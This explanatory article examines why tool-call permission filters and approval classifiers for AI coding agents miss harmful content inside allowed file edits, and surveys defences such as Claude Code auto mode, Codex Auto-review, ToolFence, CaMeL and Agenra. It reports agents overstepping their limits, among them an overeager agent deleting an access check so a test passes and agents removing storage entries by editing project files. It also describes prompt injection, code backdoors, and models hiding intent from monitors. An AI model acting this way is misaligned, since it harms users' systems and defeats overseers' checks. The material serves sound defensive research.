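# Harmful content inside permitted AI agent actions: what tool-call filters miss and what code review adds

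## What a tool-call filter checks and what it leaves unread

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools. A developer gives it a task in ordinary words, such as fixing the dates on a company's invoices, and the agent searches the project, opens and edits files, runs the tests, and keeps editing until they pass. Gumbley and Ryan add in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that the agent may also install dependencies (outside packages of code that a project relies on) and call services on the internet.

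The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request made up of a tool's name and some arguments. To change a file, the name might be "write file", and the arguments would be the file's location (its path) and the text to put there. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call.

An action-level filter allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Most of these filters are lists of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an allow rule lets a call run without confirmation, an ask rule requires a person to confirm it, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. The surrounding program enforces the rules, so an instruction in the agent's prompt cannot loosen them. An allowlist is the set of tools, commands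 or paths that the agent may use without asking.

Command rules apply only to the command as the agent wrote it, while a sandbox restricts what the program does once it starts. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a running program can change and which network addresses it can reach. The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, describes this boundary as holding whatever the command does.

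Other checks happen after the agent has done its work. Software teams keep their code under version control, which records each change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The agent or its user usually submits the diff as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Many teams also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the code with every change. A reviewer who reads the diff, or a program that analyses or runs it, performs a content check, which examines the text or code that a tool call carries rather than the kind of call it is.

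### One rule and two writes

Suppose a company keeps the source code of its invoicing software in a folder called src. A developer who is tired of confirming every edit adds a rule that lets the agent write to any file under src. The agent then makes two edits to the same file. One corrects the date format, so that 3 April no longer prints as 4 March. The other deletes the check that a user is an administrator before the software shows them other customers' invoices.

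| | Date fix | Deleted permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | write file | write file |
| Path | src/invoices.py | src/invoices.py |
| Text of the write | day now comes before month | administrator check is gone |
| Verdict of the rule | allowed | allowed |

The rule's verdict depends only on the tool and the path, so any two calls with the same tool and path get the same verdict, even if they write different text. A stricter rule of the same type would not help. If the developer takes src/invoices.py off the allowlist, the filter blocks the date fix along with the deletion.

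Products in daily use work this way. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, matches its rules for editing and writing files against the file path, according to its *Tool Permissions*. One sample configuration there approves every edit to a path that begins with src/ and refuses edits to paths that appear to hold passwords or keys. Claude Code accepts an equivalent rule. In its auto mode, a second model takes over most approvals, but edits inside the project go through without that model's review. Some research systems also check a call's other arguments and where the data in them came from.

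The design makes sense because an agent that stopped at every edit would save its user little time. Gumbley and Ryan also warn of approval fatigue, in which developers come to trust the output without understanding or verifying it. But such a filter tends to merge the questions of whether the agent may use a tool, whether it may use the tool on this target, and whether the content is harmful. The rule for src allows the tool and the target but doesn't check the content. A user who sees that a call was "allowed" can easily assume it passed all three checks.

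*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides from a UT Austin course, reduces every permission system to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Neither concerns content. A sandbox doesn't check content either, so one that permits writes to the project folder permits both writes to the invoice file. The instructor's own settings automatically approve every shell command and file edit, with about twenty deny rules against classic disasters. To compensate, the instructor makes a habit of committing and pushing all work that matters and reviewing diffs.

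Anthropic's Claude Code lets users write ask and deny rules that match the value of a single argument. It does not offer allow rules of that type, because one acceptable value does not show that the whole call is safe.

The problem is much older than AI agents. The glossary entry *trojan horse* from the US standards institute NIST defines the term as a program with a useful function and a hidden, potentially malicious one, which sometimes works by "exploiting legitimate authorizations" of whoever runs it. The security non-profit OWASP (2025) highlighted tool misuse as a threat in its first top-ten list of risks for agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) also describes harm that no single call contains. Each tool enforces its own restrictions, but an agent retrieves sensitive data through an external service and then includes it in a response that the user can see.

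### How harmful content arises

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the deleted administrator check. The agent might make an honest mistake, such as thinking the check duplicates one elsewhere. It might be overeager and, when a test fails because the test user is not an administrator, remove the check to get the result its user wanted. It might have read instructions planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). Or the model might be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such misaligned models in practice at the time, and it tuned its defences mainly to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, which it had seen in internal use.

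The harm may also come from a malicious user, such as an employee who asks the agent for the deletion and lets it take the blame, or from a model that someone has tampered with. NIST's *trojan*, the machine-learning counterpart of the older definition, is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when an attacker gives a signal and look normal otherwise.

Code-level sabotage is deliberately harmful code in a change that looks like ordinary work. A common aim is a backdoor, hidden code that gives someone who knows of it access or powers they should not have. The same line of code can be sabotage or a mistake. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 documented flaws partly by whether someone had introduced them on purpose, but conceded that "characterizing intention is tricky". A remote maintenance feature, for example,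 may also let intruders in. Landwehr and colleagues accepted that a saboteur could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident, but expected the distinction to work in practice, since people rarely write Trojan horses by mistake.

An attempt to insert a backdoor into Linux in 2003 shows how similar harmful and harmless code can look. Someone broke into a server that held a secondary copy of the source code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added two lines. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), an expert reading them casually would have seen routine error checking. But the code had one equals sign where programmers normally write two, so instead of testing whether the user was "root", the account with full control of the system, it made the user root. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) notes that developers often make this typing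 error by accident. The context was evidence against an accident here, because the function had no reason to deal with user identities.

Larry McVoy, a developer, noticed the change because it lacked the usual pointer to a record of its approval, not because anyone had caught it by reading the code. Further investigation turned up the break-in. The evidence of intent came from how the lines had been added. Some readers of the Freedom to Tinker post still wondered whether a tired developer with the right credentials might have skipped the approval process. Another post on the same blog had concluded that a serious 2006 bug in Debian, a version of Linux, was probably not a planted backdoor.

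A content check should therefore look for harm and leave intent to investigators who can examine access records and the agent's earlier steps. Landwehr and colleagues note that an accidental flaw can be just as dangerous as a deliberate one once an intruder finds it. Intent matters more for what the team does next. The team can correct a slip, but sabotage also gives it reason to doubt everything else from the same source. Intent also affects the choice of defences. Landwehr and colleagues thought that more code review and testing would be reasonably effective against accidents but much less likely to help against people who hide their work.

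### Why no content check can be complete

Even a check that reads every line has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, concerns semantic properties, meaning properties of what a program does when it runs. Whether a program ever shows an invoice to the wrong person is a semantic property, whereas whether it contains the word "password" is a property of its text, which a simple search can check. Rice proved that if some programs have a given semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the property holds.

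Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, proved the same thing for viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984). He supposed that a perfect detector existed, one that could determine whether any given program infects other programs. A program could then run the detector on itself and do the opposite of what the detector predicts, infecting nothing if it is classed as a virus and infecting other programs if it is classed as clean. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

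Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives the same limit from the halting problem, without relying on one contrived program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Evans takes any program P, redirects its file changes to a temporary copy so that it cannot infect anything itself, and adds a final step that infects a file. The combined program behaves as a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Evans notes that similar arguments cover any interesting type of behaviour, malicious or not. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such results for malware analysis includes the detection of trigger-based behaviour, in which code acts only under certain conditions, as some backdoors do. The limit also applies to an AI reviewer,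 because it is a program.

A second, independent difficulty is that the proofs assume a precise definition of the bad behaviour, and "harmful" does not have one. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements on web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the owner wants. Cohen observed that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, and that by his own definition a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. The deleted administrator check is also ambiguous, because the diff of that one file is the same whether or not the deletion is harmful. The deletion is routine cleanup if the company has just moved the check to a different file, but otherwise it lets customers read each other's invoices.

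Checking can still be useful. The theorem rules out only a check that always finishes and gives the right answer on every possible program, and Evans stresses that a check could still be right nearly all of the time. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, though no single scheme can detect them all. He suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and some misses in return for catching many viruses.

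Code reviewers can also send back any change they cannot follow and ask for a simpler one, whereas the detector in the proofs has to classify every program that anyone could write. Some harmless but convoluted work will be sent back as well.

### Detection rate, miss rate and false positive rate

Every content check makes errors, so it is useful to know how many it makes and of which type. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. A check flags 15 of the harmful changes and 49 of the harmless ones.

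The check flags 15 of the 20 harmful changes, so its detection rate, also called recall, is 75%. It misses the other 5, so its miss rate, or false negative rate, is 25%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless changes, so its false positive rate is 5%.

Even with a false positive rate of 5%, the people who follow up the flags would open 64 changes to find 15 harmful ones. The burden is heavier when harm is rarer. With 20 harmful changes among 10,000, the same check would raise 514 flags, and only about 3% would be for harmful changes.

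A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. A check that flagged every change would detect 100% of the harmful ones but also have a false positive rate of 100%, while the rule that allows all writes under src has a rate of 0% for both.

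## Claude Code's auto mode: project file edits skip the classifier

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as safe but unsuited to long tasks. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier handles most approvals. It reads the text of a command and compares it with what the user asked for, so it checks much more than a rule that matches tools and paths. But ordinary edits to the project's own files skip the classifier, and a coding agent does most of its writing in those files. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

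### The three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without further review, as does anything the user's own rules allow. Writes and edits to files inside the project directory also run without a classifier call. Anthropic exempts them because checking every routine edit would slow the agent down, and because people can review these edits through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and writes elsewhere on the machine.

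The developer of the invoicing software therefore no longer needs a rule for the src folder. By default, auto mode allows both the write to src/invoices.py that fixes the date and the one that deletes the administrator check.

The exceptions are a short list of protected paths, which hold the state of the repository and Claude Code's own configuration. The list in Anthropic's documentation includes version-control data, editor settings and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal, but not ordinary source code. In auto mode, writes to protected paths go to the classifier even if the user has a rule that allows them.

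The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. In an interactive session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

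The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot use it to argue for a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, such as web pages and command output, because prompt injection enters through them. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Without the commentary and results, the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

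### Code that the agent writes and later runs

The classifier can still review an edit later in the session, even if the edit skipped it at first. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect, not just its surface text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script before allowing the run. The classifier receives the script's text because the earlier write was a tool call.

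Code that was already in the project is harder for the classifier to judge, because it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. When the agent runs an existing script, the classifier may receive little more than the script's name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. In auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval step. These figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because the agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, and the runs without approval used a different program around the agent.

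In a second, better-controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code and both models the same, but first ran each command in a restorable sandbox and gave the approving model a report of what the command had done. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The approving model had failed mostly because it lacked evidence about what the code did.

Neither approach would do much about the deleted administrator check. Suppose the agent edits src/invoices.py and then runs the tests. The classifier's input may include the edit at that point, but the classifier has to decide whether running the tests is dangerous. It isn't, because the tests delete nothing and send nothing out. The harm comes later, when a customer opens another customer's invoice on the live system. If the agent never runs the changed code, the edit doesn't reach the classifier even in this indirect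 way. The sandbox of Wu and colleagues has a similar gap, since it covers only shell commands and observes planted code only when a later command runs it. In each case, catching the deletion is left to whoever reviews the diff.

Claude Code has since gained some checks at the point where the agent commits or pushes its work. According to Anthropic, the classifier now blocks by default any commit or push of a change that would send secrets out of the repository when run, or that would widen what a deployment exposes. Another default rule blocks the deletion of tests that guard security behaviour such as access control, though it can only apply to actions that reach the classifier. These rules weaken the claim that auto mode ignores what a project file contains, but they check for particular kinds of harm and are far from a general code review. The listed examples of wider exposure are changes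 to deployment settings, whereas the missing administrator check is an ordinary change to application code.

Version control lets people review an edit but doesn't ensure that anyone does. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode lets the agent push to any branch of the project's repository by default, including the main branch. It blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but a push straight to the main branch involves no pull request. A team that relies on diff review therefore has to require it through the repository's branch rules. Users can also add an ask rule for push commands.

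### What Anthropic measured in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, the false positive rate was 0.4%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions by Claude, which employees had refused or which were flagged afterwards. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

The fast stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the leaks, but it had a false positive rate of 8.5%. Adding the reasoning stage cut that rate by a factor of about 20 but let more dangerous actions through. This tradeoff is understandable for a product meant to reduce interruptions.

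The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so by a standard statistical estimate the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

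Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand. It also says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

None of the three sets measures sabotage in project files. The 10,000 calls show how often the classifier interferes with ordinary work, the 52 cases involve an agent overstepping its instructions, and the 1,000 attempts concern leaks. A better classifier would improve all of these numbers but still miss the deleted administrator check, because that edit is never sent to the classifier.

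### Approval fatigue and the study of 1,053 testers

Having a person approve each action instead leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they look harder at some requests than others.

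As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also reduced their prompts by writing their own rule to allow some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules, such as one that allows the project's tests to run, stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument past the classifier, and offers a setting that suspends narrow rules too.

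Anthropic then compared people with the classifier directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

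People in the study stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 of 1,053, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the classifier to a person gains 76 percentage points, because the classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved.

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall detection rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. So the commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people too, and adding the two detection rates would have overstated the benefit of using both.

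The figure of 943 depends on people behaving the same way with the classifier running, and they might not. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might read them closely, or might assume that the classifier had already dealt with anything serious. The testers also had no stake in the code, unlike a developer whose own project is at risk. The study concerned commands in permission prompts, so it provides little evidence about how people review a diff, which is a slower task with more context.

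Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

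Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the classifier had not just learned to recognise the examples it was shown.

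### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), reported much worse numbers. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster or deleting stale files from storage. They deliberately made the requests ambiguous, to varying degrees. One version names the exact job to cancel, while a vaguer one says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The test environment also held similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as other people's jobs. An answer key for each request listed what the agent was allowed to touch.

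In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 state-changing actions. A second model labeled each action by comparing it with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier (160) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it (93) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
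| All (253) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate of 81% combines two failures. The classifier allowed most of the unsafe actions it reviewed, and the 51 unsafe file edits skipped it entirely. Nearly all of those edits came from the storage tasks. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it opened the project file that tracked them and removed their entries. The agent wasn't trying to evade the classifier; it used a tool it had available.

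These edits show the exemption for project edits letting harm through in a test with no attacker. They are not code-level sabotage. The project file in the test environment stood for the storage system itself, so removing an entry counted as deleting the item. Ji and colleagues point out that the argument from version control is weaker when a project file controls a running system, because the damage may be done before anyone looks at the diff.

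Auto mode improved the final outcomes only slightly. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks. The classifier was stricter in environments labelled high-risk. Its miss rate there was 74.7% instead of 88.1%, but its false positive rate was 34.8% instead of 9.2%.

Ji and colleagues note that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, whereas the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It focused on the judgement of what a user has agreed to, which Anthropic had already described as a weakness. It also covered only one model and four kinds of synthetic task, with each request run once.

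A repeat of the test suggests that much of the failure came from what the requests left unstated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier wrongly allowed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions it reviewed, or 54%. The equivalent checker in OpenAI's Codex allowed 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code allowed 28 of 35. But of the 143 out-of-scope actions the three checkers reviewed, 132 broke rules that neither the request nor any earlier tool output had stated, such as a rule that the agent may delete only its user's own files, so a careful person with the same information would also have had to guess.

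Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what was in scope, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's classifier now missed 2 of the 24, compared with 16 in a fresh run on the original wording. It also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received the clearer requests from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using stronger models did not make up for the missing sentence. Across ten model settings with the original requests, even the one that best separated permitted from out-of-scope actions missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

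The experiment also measured how withholding tool results affects the classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier query. Given the scope but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were included. Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in those results, so the experiment cannot show how much protection against prompt injection a product would lose by including them.

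### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature but sets the boundary for review in a different place. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a set folder and run commands without network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustration from internal use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

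Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier even if they affect only the project, while Codex runs the same commands without review as long as they stay in the sandbox. Neither reviews the edit to src/invoices.py. If the agent then runs the edited code, Claude Code's classifier can check it, but Codex's Auto-review can do so only if the run needs to leave the sandbox. The sandbox limits what the code can do during the session, but offers no protection once the company has merged and deployed it.

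On OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious. OpenAI's test cases differ from Anthropic's, so these rates don't show which product is safer. The 93% miss rate that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't describe Codex in its default setup, because they had Codex submit commands inside the sandbox for approval. Their records do show a weakness in Auto-review, which sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised but still approved it because the likely damage seemed small.

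One test ran the same attacks against both products. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and reports that none succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode could make little difference. Auto-review made a larger difference, reducing the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly afterwards. The attacks aimed at things like data theft and financial fraud, and the results don't extend to harmful code left in a project.

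Trębacz and colleagues caution against relying on Auto-review to stop a model strategically hiding its intent, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox "in ways Auto-review never sees". They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, such as reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI also has a separate AI reviewer that reads code changes.

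## Permission systems that also check arguments and data sources

Auto mode's classifier and Codex's Auto-review both depend on a language model's judgement of each action. Several research systems instead rely mainly on fixed rules that check each argument of a tool call and where its value came from. These rules work well when planted text has steered an agent towards the wrong recipient or account, but they do little to stop a harmful file edit because they don't check what the file's text does.

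*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. While doing this, the agent reads a message from someone else with instructions to use a different account. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a filter that allows the payment tool lets either one through, and only a rule about the recipient can stop the wrong one.

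In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules could add. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. They gave each defence the calls that an attack would need, and counted the attack as open if the defence allowed all of them. An allowlist of exactly the tools each task requires left 99 of 609 attacks open, and also fixing the exact arguments reduced that to one.

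That near-perfect list came from the benchmark's answer key, but a real system has to work out the right arguments from the user's request. Four research defences in their standard setups left between 16 and 46 attacks open, and auto mode's classifier left 74 of 581 open.

### ToolFence: permissions from the user's request

Before the agent starts work, ToolFence has a separate language model turn the user's request into a list of permissions. This model receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so text planted in an email or web page cannot influence it. Each permission names a tool, the effect it may have and how many times the agent may use it. It also sets one of three conditions for each argument:

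- The argument must equal a value fixed in advance, taken from the request or a trusted record.
- The argument must come from a named part of a named tool's output.
- The argument is free, meaning that the agent may choose any value.

For the bill, the amount must be $100, the recipient must come from the bill file, and the agent may pay only once. When the agent proposes a payment, an ordinary program, not a language model, checks the call against these conditions. If the bill names BillPay, a payment of $100 to BillPay passes. A payment to Mallory fails because that name wasn't in the bill, even though the agent read it elsewhere. A second payment to BillPay also fails because the agent has already paid once.

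The initial list may leave out a step the task turns out to need, such as searching a drive for an attachment. ToolFence then has another language model decide whether to grant the missing permission. If that model approves, the agent proposes the call again and the program checks its arguments as usual.

Li and colleagues tested how much the argument conditions contribute by removing them from ToolFence. On a benchmark that combines planted text with false memories, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time against an unprotected Llama 3.3 70B agent and 5.1% of the time with the full system. Without the argument conditions, the rate rose to 24.0%. Removing the option to add permissions during a task hardly changed the attack rate, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

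In a separate test of the permission rules, all five harmful calls that ToolFence still allowed came from one task, in which the user's own request included the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues accept that no check on the number's origin could have caught the problem, because the number did come from the user.

### CaMeL: where data came from and where it may go

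Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts values from them. CaMeL then runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and proposes an extension that checks the program before it runs.

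Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's email address there and send him a message about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the posts. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to extract a false address, but that address is tagged as coming from the channel, so a policy can block messages to it. Tags also record who may read each piece of data, so a policy can stop the agent from sending a private document to anyone else.

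Li and colleagues ran CaMeL and ToolFence on the same four benchmarks. The table gives their results for an agent based on the model Qwen3-max. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted text) | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0.0% / 43.1% | 0.0% / 64.3% |
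| ASB (planted text and false memories) | 40.2% / 71.5% | 10.4% / 45.3% | 4.2% / 67.2% |
| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% / 62.4% | 35.2% / 40.1% | 29.4% / 61.1% |
| MCPTox (instructions in tool descriptions) | 38.1% / 67.2% | 12.3% / 44.4% | 6.1% / 65.4% |

CaMeL stops every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completes about a third fewer tasks and takes much longer. Over 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) had earlier found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task. CaMeL and ToolFence both do much worse on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job.

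CaMeL's effect on task completion depends on the model. Sharma and colleagues found that it reduced completion from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 77.3% to 73.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet 5, CaMeL refused 594 of 1,432 calls that the agent could legitimately have made for the tasks. Their count of 16 open attacks for CaMeL is consistent with the 0% in the table because they counted every attack that the defence would allow if the agent proposed it, while Li and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded in actual runs.

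Fan, Li and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost work in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) by giving each argument its own trust requirement. If a user wants a summary of a web page emailed to their boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. With the three strongest of five models, their system stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, which was still 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

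Labeling errors can also weaken these systems. Fan and colleagues automatically labeled 20 real tools and got 87.1% of the argument roles and 77.4% of the data sources right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that a guarantee based on data tracking holds only where data is tracked, and gives examples of gaps in CaMeL's tracking.

### Agenra: what the proofs cover

Agenra is a policy language for agent permissions. Its core is written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) works through a task in which an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, and can send them at most once.

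The developers write the policy before the agent starts. It labels the report Confidential. A function called Sanitize picks out the approved fields, and its output is labeled Public. Only Public data may be sent by email. Alice's address must come from a specific directory lookup. The user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application both allow a single send. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher of their sensitivity levels and counts as trusted only if both inputs were trusted. Pasting the public summary into the confidential report therefore doesn't make the report public.

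Shivakumar and colleagues prove several properties of this system:

- If the policy requires an argument to come from a particular function, every call that Agenra allows meets that requirement. Identical text from somewhere else does not qualify.
- No email that Agenra allows contains data derived from a confidential source, unless the data has passed through a trusted release step such as Sanitize. Lean checks a restricted form of this result for the running system.
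- The agent cannot exceed the limit on any permission, and Alice's address can come only from the chosen lookup.
- Certain changes to a policy keep every sequence of calls that the old version allowed.

The last property matters because loosening a policy can break a task that used to work. Suppose one permission covers a single deletion of file B and the next covers a single deletion of file A. A developer widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, because the remaining permission covers only A. In a test set of 51 policy changes, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the required sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails preserves every old sequence but also allows a second send.

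The proofs assume that the policy describes the task correctly, the source labels are right and the system tracks every dependency between values. They also assume that each tool does only what its description declares, calls run one at a time and the Python code around the Lean core works. Sanitize must remove the private fields from the text, since relabeling the text doesn't remove them.

An early version of the report policy had such a gap because it required the email to be public but didn't require it to come from Sanitize. Replaying calls recorded in earlier trials, Shivakumar and colleagues found five that would have sent Alice unrelated public text. Agenra allowed all five because they obeyed the policy. A new rule about the source of the email blocked them, but the agent could still run Sanitize on an attacker's text and send the result until the developers added another rule about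 what goes into Sanitize.

In trials with 20 attacked runs per setup, an unprotected agent based on Qwen sent the private report 15 times, and one based on Hermes sent it once. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, as did a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand. Neither guard helped the agents complete more tasks under attack, where the Qwen agent still completed 5 of 20 and the Hermes agent 10. Both completed all their tasks when there was no attack. These trials used the early policy, so they don't test the later rules.

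Agenra needs little computing time. A sequence of three to five calls took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, plus 22 milliseconds to install the policy. Writing correct policies is probably the larger burden, but Shivakumar and colleagues have not studied how much work it takes.

### Code has no short list of acceptable values

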